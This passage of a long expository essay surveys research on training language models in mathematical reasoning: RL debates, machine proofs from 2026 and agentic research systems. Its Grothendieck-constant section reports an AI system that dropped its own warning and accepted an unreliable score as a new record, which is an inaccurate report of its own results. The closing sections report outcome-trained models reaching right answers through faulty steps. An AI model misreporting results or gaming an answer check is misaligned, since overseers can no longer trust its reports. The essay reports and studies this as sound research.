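4. The researchers retrain the original TinyLlama on the passages and the selected thoughts, and the new model writes the thoughts for the next round.

A thought gets more weight if it makes the passage likely and would have been plausible before anyone saw the passage. A thought such as "use (n+1)ⁿ because it works" makes Pólya's next line easy to predict, but it would have been an unlikely thought beforehand. The weighting thus has something in common with Pólya's idea of a motivated proof. But the model itself supplies all the probabilities, and no step in the loop checks whether a thought is true.

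Scores on MATH rose for three rounds, and for a fourth when Ruan and colleagues gave each model some practice on the benchmark's training problems before the test. The models did better than copies trained on the same number of tokens of raw text, although this comparison leaves out the computing needed to write the thoughts. GPT-4o-mini contributed only at the start, so its knowledge cannot easily explain why later rounds improved on earlier ones. But TinyLlama had still learned from this stronger model what a useful thought looks like. On GSM8K, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems, scores without practice fell from round to round. Ruan and colleagues suspect that training on so much mathematical text had made the model worse at understanding ordinary language.

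In *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) trained Google's Gemma2-9B without a larger teacher. They used 150,000 passages on science and mathematics, each accompanied by thoughts that the instruction-tuned version of the same model had written. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the original model scored 65.8%. Further training on the plain passages raised this to 67.3%, and training on passages with thoughts raised it to 69.1%. The thoughts still helped when both models had trained on the same number of tokens. When the experiment was repeated with US court opinions, adding thoughts even improved the model's score on science questions, from 66.2% with plain legal text to 68.3%.

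One of their published samples concerns a lemma about three number systems, each inside the next. The lemma is that any number solving a polynomial equation with coefficients from the smallest system also solves one with coefficients from the middle system. The printed proof consists only of the claim that this is immediate from the definitions. It leaves out the reason, which is that the smallest system lies inside the middle one, so the same equation works. The generated thought starts with an irrelevant reason, that the smallest system lies inside the largest, and reaches the correct one only later. It also includes "Hmm" and "Wait" because the researchers wanted the thoughts to sound human.

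The model recovered a routine step here, but it made up the hesitation. It would also have to make up failed attempts, because finished papers leave out mistakes, such as Tao's team forgetting the thirteenth term. Invented thoughts can evidently still be good training material, even though they do not record how the proof was discovered. MMLU and MATH are graded only on final answers, so the scores do not show whether the models became better at proofs.

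### Training on mistakes and searches

A program can generate real failed attempts by searching for solutions and recording everything it tries. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues did this in a 2024 paper, *Stream of Search*, using a number puzzle called Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 2, 5, 6 and 8 and the target is 44. A player might start with 6 × 8 = 48, find no way to get from there to 44 with the 5 and the 2, and go back to try 5 × 8 + 6 − 2, which works. The researchers trained one model on complete searches, including the dead ends, and another only on the best route to each solution. The model trained on complete searches was better at solving new puzzles.

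In the same year, *Physics of Language Models*, a series of papers, described models trained on artificial school-arithmetic problems. Some of the solutions contained a wrong step followed immediately by a correction. Models trained on these solutions were more accurate than models trained on the same amount of error-free text. In both studies, though, a computer produced the mistakes, and the tasks were far simpler than research. The results make it plausible that mathematicians' mistakes would be useful training data, but neither study tested this.

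Later work linked such habits to how much models gain from reinforcement learning. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) describes experiments on four: checking a result, backtracking from an approach that fails, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Some models showed few of these habits and initially gained little from reinforcement learning on Countdown. After brief training on examples that contained the habits, they gained much more from it. Examples with wrong answers helped about as much as correct ones, as long as they contained the habits.

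Because the researchers added the habits themselves and then measured the effect, this is good evidence that the habits cause the improvement. It also supports the idea that accounts of failed attempts can be worth keeping. However, checking and backtracking are very general skills, which the models picked up from only a few examples. Knowing when to add adjustable factors to AM–GM is much more specific, and this experiment doesn't show how many examples a model would need to learn it.

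### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model could develop some of these habits without special examples. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek created the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, V3, which had learned only by predicting text. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for setting out its work in the required format, but did not grade its individual steps.

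The training method, GRPO, compares a model's attempts at the same problem. If one attempt in eight is correct, the average reward is 1/8. Training makes the correct attempt more likely because it scored above the average, and makes the other seven less likely.

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The score reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of many answers to each problem. The model's responses grew longer during training, and it began to reconsider what it had written, often after a word such as "wait". DeepSeek called one such change an "aha moment". The model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek first gave its main model, R1, some worked examples, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports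 that R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME.

R1-Zero could be cited as evidence that practice can replace written records of reasoning, since outcome supervision produced long, self-correcting reasoning that nobody had written for it to imitate. But its base model, V3, had already been trained on a huge amount of text, including some in which people change their minds. Other researchers therefore asked whether reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason or had only made it use an ability it already had.

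### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the others scores 50% however many attempts it gets. A model that has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt scores 2% with one attempt but 99% with 256.

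The real models showed a milder version of this pattern. Those trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but their base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problem set, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead after 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models more likely to use reasoning they already had, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve. They found that a model could learn new patterns of reasoning through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's output.

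Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers, since a model that makes a thousand attempts may reach the right number through faulty reasoning. They had another model check the reasoning as well as the answer, and counted only attempts in which both were correct. On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning outperformed its base model at every k they tried, up to 1,024.

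They also proved that GRPO tends to make correct reasoning more likely even though it rewards only answers. The proof assumes that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does, which is reasonable for most competition problems. But the theorem is about how often a model reasons correctly, so it doesn't settle whether the base model could already do so occasionally.

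Yue and colleagues checked for lucky answers by reading solutions to problems that the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was sound. On AIME, only six cases were clear, and five of those were sound. Guessing therefore cannot explain all of the base models' success, but these samples are too small to show how much of their success on hard problems was luck.

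*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) examined where the gains come from by comparing 20 released models with their starting models on physics and mathematics problems. With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens per answer, 82% of the change in score came from whether the model finished within the limit. When models had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain came from being right more often on problems that the starting model could sometimes solve.

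Yang counted a problem as newly solved if the starting model had failed in all eight attempts, and subtracted the problems that only the starting model solved. The net gain was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. Eight attempts is a lenient standard, because a problem that the starting model solves once in a hundred tries would usually count as new. When Yang rechecked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, about five held up. But all 20 starting models had already learned to write long chains of thought, so the result doesn't apply directly to a case like R1-Zero.

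Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for where a trained model departs from its base model. They studied a model with 4 billion parameters whose score on 120 AIME problems had risen from 10.0% to 19.3% after reinforcement learning. They let the base model write each solution, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. This changed only about 4% of tokens and raised the base model's score to 18.4%.

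Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised the score to 13.2%. But most of the benefit came from later choices, and Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce it by inserting words like "Wait" according to fixed rules. With 256 attempts, the base model with borrowed tokens solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. This fits the finding that reinforcement learning narrows what a model tries.

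The experiment suggests that the base model could do most of the reasoning but made poor choices at a few points. A few choices can still be hard to find, like the (n+1)ⁿ in Pólya's proof, which is only a few symbols long. The trained model helped the base model at each of those points, so the experiment doesn't show that the base model could find the right choices alone.

### Where the strategies come from

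Researchers cannot easily search everything a large model has read to find out whether it has seen a strategy before. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) avoids this problem by inventing an unfamiliar arithmetic, which uses a clock with 11 positions, numbered 0 to 10, and gives the numbers new names. In one problem, adding 3 and then 1 to an unknown number gives 3. The model can solve this by writing an equation, which the paper calls forward reasoning, or by undoing the steps, which it calls backward reasoning. Undoing the steps gives 3 − 1 = 2, then 2 − 3 = −1, which is 10 on this clock.

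Forward reasoning works best for ordinary calculations, and backward reasoning for finding an unknown. Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave some copies of a small model examples of only one strategy and other copies a random mixture of the two, then trained them with reinforcement learning on longer problems. Copies shown only forward reasoning levelled off at about 60%, and those shown only backward reasoning at about 50%. Copies shown both reached at least 95%, mainly because they learned which strategy suited which problem. Reinforcement learning also improved the existing strategies, but no new strategy appeared in any run.

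If that is true of larger models, learning to reason depends on having at least some examples of the right kind of reasoning in the pretraining text. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studied how rare such examples can be. The researchers returned to the parity puzzle, this time using all 50 bits in a row. A quarter of their training examples showed the partial results, and the rest gave only the answer. After about ten million examples, a model trained only to predict the next token was still guessing when it gave its most likely response. Once they switched to reinforcement learning, its accuracy quickly rose to 100%.

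Training only on correct attempts makes worked solutions more common, because they are right more often than guesses. Suppose that in 25 of 100 attempts the model imitates the worked examples, writing out the partial results and getting the right answer. In the other 75 it guesses, and about half of those guesses are right. Worked solutions then make up 25 of the roughly 62 correct attempts, or 40%. After another round the share is 57%, and it keeps growing. Tsilivis and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that this process succeeds quickly unless worked examples are exponentially rare in the original data.

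This result helps reconcile the two sides of the dispute. Reinforcement learning only amplified something the model could already do, yet the model went from guessing to perfect accuracy. The result also suggests that mathematicians might not need to record much, since a few good explanations scattered through lectures and forums could be enough for a model to build on. But one type of worked solution fits every case of this puzzle, whereas research requires many strategies, and nobody knows how many of them appear in print.

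### Combining familiar skills

A strategy can be new even if each of its parts is familiar. The short proof of Carleman's inequality, for example, combines a standard inequality, adjustable factors and a sum whose terms cancel. If reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills, the model could produce strategies well beyond those in its training text.

Early results were mixed. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning made models good at separate mathematical skills, but they usually failed when a problem required two skills together. On problems that needed a different strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports more success with Countdown puzzles. After reinforcement learning, the models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on and build solutions with structures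 absent from training.

The choice of training problems may explain some of this difference. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two problems so that a model needs the answer to one before it can start the other. Models trained on these pairs did much better on chains of three problems. One with 4 billion parameters scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning on separate problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while practising the skills separately may not be enough for a model to combine them.

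The *OMEGA* models had practised their skills separately, so their failures do not show that reinforcement learning cannot teach models to combine skills. However, in the later experiments the researchers had already decided which skills belonged together, whereas a mathematician looking for a proof usually has to work that out.

### When every attempt fails

GRPO compares each attempt at a problem with the average of all the attempts. If all eight attempts earn zero, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. This is likely to happen with unsolved research problems, at least if only a complete solution earns a reward.

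Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, dealt with this by adding a few worked examples where practice was failing. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those it could barely solve or narrowly failed to solve. They chose 20 of these and briefly trained the model on a teacher's solutions, which included alternative approaches and checks. Then they applied reinforcement learning as usual, and repeated the whole procedure twice.

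Across the five models Cai and colleagues tested, their method raised the share of problems a model could solve within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base model. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This measure still counts lucky answers, which is why Wen and colleagues objected to pass@k. Cai and colleagues also changed which problems the models practised on, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the worked examples.

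Even so, this experiment comes closest to testing whether records add something to practice. About 60 accounts of how to approach a problem, together with a better choice of exercises, produced a gain that ordinary practice did not. A model wrote those accounts, and the problems had known answers. None of the experiments used mathematicians' own records of discovery.

The models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, except for R1-Zero, which has 671 billion. Yang mentions earlier work in which longer reinforcement learning did increase the range of problems a model could solve, and Yue and colleagues suggested that more training and better exploration might do the same. The companies behind the theorems of 2026 train much larger models, so the limits found in small models may not apply to theirs.

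## What the machine proofs of 2026 show

The theorems that machines proved in 2026 are a harder test of the three views than the training experiments, but the companies behind the proofs have published much less about their methods.

### How three of the results came about

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is written in Lean rather than as a conventional paper, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that it has 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, compiled every file and ran the proof through two independently written checkers, neither of which found an error.

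Alpöge described the argument as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method relies on repeated zeros. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a fivefold zero at every point of a set, the set has at most 20 points. Mathematicians normally detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but differentiation has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how they solved this problem. Alpöge steered the work towards a situation that resembled a simpler case he understood. Claude then suggested imitating repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, a known operation in number theory. To study the primes up to X, the chain would have √X links, or a thousand links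 for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this one suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize problems asked whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time, and on 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that it can. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* problems reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours. Groups of agents pursued different lines of reasoning, and OpenAI researchers passed useful ideas between them. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company used an unreleased model and put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

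Earlier work by mathematicians had already suggested where the agents might look. The official problem allows an outside force to act on the fluid. Most experts left this force out because they assumed it would make no difference, but Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa saw that it might be enough to cause a blow-up by itself. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, spent about a year developing this approach with Anthropic's models. In August they proved that solutions to a simpler set of equations, for fluids without friction, can blow up. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says it started work because of rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and denies using the pair's prompts or proofs. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result than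 OpenAI's.

The third result is much shorter. In July Alpöge posted a three-line counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with the work that led to the formula.

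### What came from text, practice and people

Much of the material for these results came from human mathematicians. The Riemann proof extends Stepanov's argument, and the Navier–Stokes proof uses Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) quotes Gowers as saying that the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", although he thought no human deserved credit for the solution itself.

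A model can also consult the literature while it works. Anthropic describes an earlier project in which Claude found a new result about the Riemann zeta function, which the hypothesis is about. Claude had copies of itself review the proofs, search for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. It also downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had found the result before. Two of the company's mathematicians then studied the work to understand what was new.

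The companies have not disclosed how much of the models' skill came from practice against a checker. OpenAI published a formal proof alongside its readable Navier–Stokes proof, and Cook (2026) notes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that several other recent AI results also came with proofs in Lean. These show that the systems can write proofs that a checker accepts, but not that the models learned their mathematics by practicing against one. In *A Modest Proposal*, a blog post published the day after OpenAI's announcement, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objected that such results arrive with no information about how the company achieved them.

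People's contributions are easier to identify, and they varied. Mathew asked a question. OpenAI's researchers chose the problems and moved ideas between groups of agents. Alpöge did more, and Quanta Magazine judges that the Riemann proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. That judgement rests largely on Alpöge's own account.

These results make it hard to argue that models need records of how mathematicians work before they can do important mathematics. But the results do not show that such records are useless, because the companies may already have some. A mathematician who spends a year working with a model types in partial results, failed attempts and reasons for changing course. That conversation is the kind of record of discovery that Frieder and colleagues wanted to collect, and the company that runs the model may have it. The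 Navier–Stokes dispute is partly about this. Axios describes the central question as whether researchers can safely use a company's tools for unpublished work.

The Riemann proof also bears on Bessis's complaint that machine proofs add nothing useful to later work. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with a result about determinants that OpenAI had just announced, and ends with the finished proof on 16 November. OpenAI had released the determinant result with hundreds of other machine-generated papers. So at least one idea from a machine proof helped someone else within six weeks, though that person was an expert working with another powerful model.

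### Working backwards from a proof

Anyone trying to understand these proofs now has the same problem developers had with human papers. The argument is complete, but the reader has to work out the ideas behind it.

That work has barely begun for the Riemann proof. Alpöge published a short note with the Lean files, but Quanta Magazine reports that experts could not make sense of its broad outline. One told the magazine that the formal proof was the only reason to take the note seriously. Alpöge announced the result before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it.

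Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein posted the second draft of a 265-page guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 hypotheses stated in the language of ordinary number theory, but it doesn't prove any of them. Lean has already confirmed that the theorem is true, so the gap is only in the explanation. A reader can see how the last part of the argument works but must still trust the computer for the rest.

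On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Most of the first proof was therefore unnecessary. They also posted a "readable" edition about four times as long as the compact one.

Many mathematicians want explanations of the Riemann hypothesis proof. Hundreds crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). But shortly after the proof was announced, Williams wrote in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) that it was too long, broad and rough for anyone to say whether it contained ideas that would help elsewhere.

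The disproof of Erdős's conjecture was much easier to absorb. Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model Disproved a Famous Math Conjecture* reports that the mathematician Will Sawin received the proof from OpenAI around a Friday night, thought about it all weekend, and by Monday had decided to write a paper improving on it. A specialist could build on the argument quickly because it was short enough to read and used mathematics he knew.

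### Tao's explanation of the Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian counterexample is small enough to follow the whole process. A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and calculates new ones using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Some maps are reversible near every point, which means that two inputs sufficiently close together never give the same output. The conjecture said that if a polynomial map has this property for complex numbers, and has as many outputs as inputs, then it is reversible everywhere. Claude's map takes x, y and z and returns three numbers:

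1. (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
2. y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
3. 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. Calculating its Jacobian determinant confirms that it is reversible near every point, because the determinant is −2 everywhere and therefore never zero.

Checking this takes a few minutes, but the formula doesn't show how it was found. The determinant could have contained about 1,300 non-constant terms, but they all cancel. A general polynomial of this size has only 120 adjustable coefficients, so Tao thought it very unlikely that anyone could find such a map by brute force.

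The day after the announcement, Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), in which he builds the map from a familiar operation, multiplying two polynomials:

1. Multiply a polynomial with one root by a polynomial with two. The product (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can arise in three ways, because the first factor could be t − 1, t − 2 or t − 3. Three different inputs give the same output, so the operation has no inverse.
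2. Near any one of those inputs, the operation is reversible. Suppose the first factor is t − 1, and a small change to the product moves its roots to 1.01, 2 and 3. The first factor must now be t − 1.01. This works as long as the two factors have no root in common.
3. Doubling one factor and halving the other leaves the product unchanged, which would spoil step 2. Tao prevents this by requiring a quantity called the resultant to equal 1. Since the resultant is 0 whenever the factors share a root, this also guarantees the condition in step 2.
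4. The remaining pairs of factors form a curved four-dimensional space, but the conjecture is about ordinary flat space. Tao keeps only the pairs whose product has a particular coefficient equal to 1. These form a three-dimensional space, and a polynomial change of variables turns it into the ordinary one.

Writing the operation in the new variables gives Claude's formula, apart from trivial changes. The first three steps are natural once someone has thought of multiplying polynomials. The fourth is still partly a coincidence. Tao could have taken three basic types of slice, and only one is flat. That depends on the equations bc = 1 and b²c = 1 having a single solution, b = c = 1, when equations of those degrees could have as many as six. Tao verified the step by calculation but says he lacks "a completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it.

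This is close to a motivated proof in Pólya's sense. We can't tell from it whether Claude thought about multiplying polynomials or arrived at the formula in some other way. Tao also had help, since other people had already explained the example in geometric terms, and he discussed the problem with a chatbot and used it to check calculations. People and models can evidently supply a missing explanation together, at least for a result this short.

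*Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, uses simple properties to explain which combinations of x, y and z appear in the formula, but leaves their coefficients as an open problem. Tao's construction produces the coefficients too.

### Who has to understand a proof

Before 2026, a mathematician who published a proof could normally answer questions about it. David Holmes co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed. He told Quanta Magazine that authorship used to mean having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility for mistakes and being able to explain the work to others. A language model cannot fill all these roles, and a person who publishes a model's proof may not fill them either. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, and the share that use it is probably much higher.

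Some institutions have started to ask for evidence that authors understand their papers. Hexagon, a new website for mathematics papers not yet peer reviewed, requires contributors to state how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it they understand. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each submission to its 2027 meeting to include a video of an author explaining the work. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may still use AI.

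The video is a weaker test than the expert-level talk Tao proposed, because nobody can interrupt a recording to ask why a step is there, and an author could rehearse an explanation that a model wrote. But even that author would have to give an explanation, which a Lean file does not contain. De Toffoli and Duede's worry about proofs that people cannot share now affects what a conference will accept.

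### Judgement in the search for the Grothendieck constant

We can learn little about research judgement from the famous theorems, because the companies have published few details of the searches. Smaller projects by university researchers are more informative. Li, Saha and colleagues kept a record of the system they ran from 16 June to 24 July for *Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant* (2026).

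The problem starts with a table of numbers. Each row and each column gets a label of +1 or −1, and each entry is multiplied by the labels of its row and column. The goal is to choose the labels that make the sum of the results as large as possible. If the rows of the table are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the largest sum is 2. For large tables the best labels are hard to find, so computer scientists solve an easier problem. They replace each label with an arrow of length 1 that can point in any direction, and multiply each entry by the cosine of the angle between its row's arrow and its column's arrow. In the small example this raises the largest sum to 2√2, which is about 1.41 times the true answer. The Grothendieck constant is the smallest number that this ratio never exceeds for any table. Before this work, mathematicians knew only that it lies between about 1.677 and 1.782.

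Li and colleagues combined a reasoning model (OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Pro, later GPT-5.6-Sol) with an Anthropic coding agent that ran experiments. The system worked in about 240 sessions and began each one by reading reports from earlier sessions. The researchers left instructions for it in a file about 40 times. Using the reasoning model cost roughly $5,400.

At first the system tried to lower the upper limit by finding better rounding schemes, which are rules for turning the arrows back into labels. The curve describing a scheme's performance starts b₁t + b₃t³, where t is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. A good scheme has a large b₁ and a nearly straight curve, so the system tried to cancel the cubic term. But each time it cancelled the term, b₁ fell. In sessions 12 to 17 it tried six ways around this obstacle, which all failed for the same reason, and it recorded the failures before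 beginning a seventh attempt.

The researchers then told the model to stop and try to prove that the obstacle was unavoidable. Assaf Naor and Oded Regev had shown that combinations of such schemes can come arbitrarily close to the true constant, so a limit on every scheme would give a lower bound on the constant. The instruction contained no new mathematics, and the original problem statement had already suggested the idea.

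The system soon proved a limit for two-dimensional schemes, but then spent 14 sessions failing to extend it to all of them. The researchers intervened again, telling it to work only on theory for several sessions. In session 56 it found the idea it needed. Mixing two schemes averages their values of b₁ and b₃, and many conditions do not survive averaging. For example, the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both satisfy xy = 0, but their average, (½, ½), does not. A linear inequality does survive, and the system proved that every scheme satisfies this one:

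b₃ ≥ 2b₁ − 11/6

In the ideal case of a straight line, b₃ is zero, so b₁ can be at most 11/12. That makes the Grothendieck constant at least π/(2 × 11/12) = 6π/11, or about 1.714. The system tended to pursue the strongest inequality of this type, and the researchers had to tell it to finish one it could prove. It completed its first full write-up about a day after finding the key idea, and Li and colleagues later verified the proof themselves.

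The system also lost track of a warning and a test that it had produced itself. In session 4 it built a fast way to score rounding schemes and noted that the scores were safe only for exploration. Later summaries dropped the note, and in session 44 the system accepted an unreliable score as the new record. It had proved a test in session 8 that would have exposed the error, but had lost track of it by then. It withdrew the record only after proving the test again, 25 days later.

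Li and colleagues conclude that the system was strong at carrying out a plan but much weaker at choosing one. They suggest that its training explains this, because papers leave out changes of direction and automatic checkers cannot easily reward them. They think its training also explains the lost warnings, because each new summary looked more like a finished paper, which states results and leaves out doubts.

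This is the most direct link anyone has drawn between what papers omit and how a strong system fails. It is still a hypothesis, because Li and colleagues did not train a model on different material to see whether it behaved better. People also drop caveats when they retell things, so the lost warning may have little to do with mathematical papers. And because the researchers stepped in, nobody knows whether the system would have changed its approach by itself after a seventh or tenth failure. The case involves one problem and models that were publicly available in mid-2026. Li and colleagues note that OpenAI's Astra, then unreleased, found the core results for ten open problems without human guidance.

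### Choosing the next question

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Like a Mathematician*, tried to improve a system's choices by dividing the work. Forward workers prove the next planned step. A backward scout starts from the final theorem and looks for statements that would be enough to prove it. An adversarial scout looks for counterexamples to the steps the others rely on. A coordinator reads their reports and sets the next task, while a separate verifier checks each proof before the system stores it.

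For example, Joseph Yukich asked in 1989 about the lowest transport cost of spreading sand evenly over a square when it starts in equal piles at n random points. He wanted to know whether this cost, divided by √(log n / n), approaches a fixed positive number as n grows. Mathematicians already knew the number for a square whose opposite edges are joined, so the system tried to show that joining the edges does not change it.

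One can calculate the cost by assigning a height to every location, with a limit on how steep the slopes may be. The forward workers' approach was to adjust each of these height maps so that opposite edges matched, with an adjustment that depended only on the heights at the edges. The adversarial scout found maps that were already as steep as the rules allowed, which any such adjustment would make too steep. Meanwhile, the backward scout had found that the theorem needed only the average, over random patterns, of the best score that any map achieves, rather than a valid adjustment of every map.

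The coordinator therefore changed the task. The system took pairs of similar maps and used half the difference between them, which is easy to flatten near the edges. Suppose the highest score in a group is 7 and the lowest is −3. The highest score for a half-difference is then (7 + 3)/2 = 5. Reversing the random pattern changes the highest original score to 3, and the average of 7 and 3 is also 5. Replacing the maps with half-differences therefore leaves the average highest score unchanged. The system finished the proof this way, and Lean checked the result.

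Huang and colleagues also compared their system with an existing one, Danus, on two other open problems. Their system solved both, while Danus reached only conditional results. One problem was whether the volumes that a plasma can occupy inside a fixed ring-shaped vessel cover a positive length on the number line. Danus showed how a continuous family of suitable surfaces would give an interval of volumes, but could not find such a family. The backward scout found that the allowed volumes could have gaps and still cover a positive length. It also proposed fixing the volume first and then looking for a magnetic field to support it, so that different solutions were certain to have different volumes.

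They say the most persistent failure they saw was a sequence of correct proofs "that led away from the problem". A checker accepts every proof in such a sequence, so it gives a system meant to collect checked results no signal to stop.

However, the comparison with Danus cannot show that the scouts made the difference, because the two systems ran under different conditions and Huang and colleagues did not remove one scout at a time to measure its effect. They also chose the problems and describe their own system's successes, so the method's failure rate cannot be estimated from the study.

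Together, the two studies suggest that the models' poor judgement is not simply due to missing knowledge. Li and colleagues found that their system could usually step back and compare its failures when told to, but did not do so on its own when it needed to. Huang and colleagues built that prompt into their system by giving one agent the permanent job of asking what the theorem requires. This advice has been in print since Pólya's books on problem solving, so it was very likely already in the models' training data. If a standing instruction is enough, developers may need fewer new records of mathematicians at work than Li and colleagues suppose.

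Huang and colleagues describe an experiment that could test this. Several versions of a system would start from the same stalled proof, with the same model, computing budget and stopping rule. Researchers would then compare the versions by whether the tasks they chose next helped prove the original theorem. This is difficult because a good choice may not help until much later. Early in its work on Yukich's problem, the system tried an argument about adding points one at a time and set it aside when that route stalled. The argument later supplied a necessary part of the final proof.

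## What rewarding each step teaches a model

Huang and colleagues found that a system can go wrong even when every proof it writes is correct. Process supervision grades a model's reasoning as well as its result, but it may not fix this, because the grader still has to decide which reasoning to reward. Discovering a proof involves failed attempts and false assumptions that the finished proof leaves out. If a grader rewards only steps that would belong in a finished proof, a model may learn to write good proofs but avoid the kind of exploration needed to find them.

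### Early experiments with step labels

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind published the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of training for language models, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They used a 70-billion-parameter model and the arithmetic word problems of GSM8K. One version of the model imitated complete solutions written by people, which the researchers count as process supervision. Another wrote its own solutions and trained on those that reached the right answer. The two versions gave wrong answers about equally often, on 22.3% and 23.5% of problems respectively.

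Their reasoning differed much more. When the final answer was right, human raters found a faulty step in 11.4% of the imitating model's solutions and 19.8% of solutions by the model trained on answers. One problem was to find how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model trained on answers correctly gave 12, but its steps included the statements that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day".

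Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, separate models that score solutions. One learned from 9,856 step labels, which came from annotators marking the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Another learned only from whether each final answer was right. When the imitating model wrote 96 solutions to a problem and a reward model helped to choose one, the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning fell from 11.4% to 3.5% with step labels and to 4.4% with outcome labels. The reward model trained on outcomes had apparently learned to check steps. Its scores agreed with the annotators' step labels 85% of the time, but with its own outcome labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that it found recognising a sound step easier than working out the answer.

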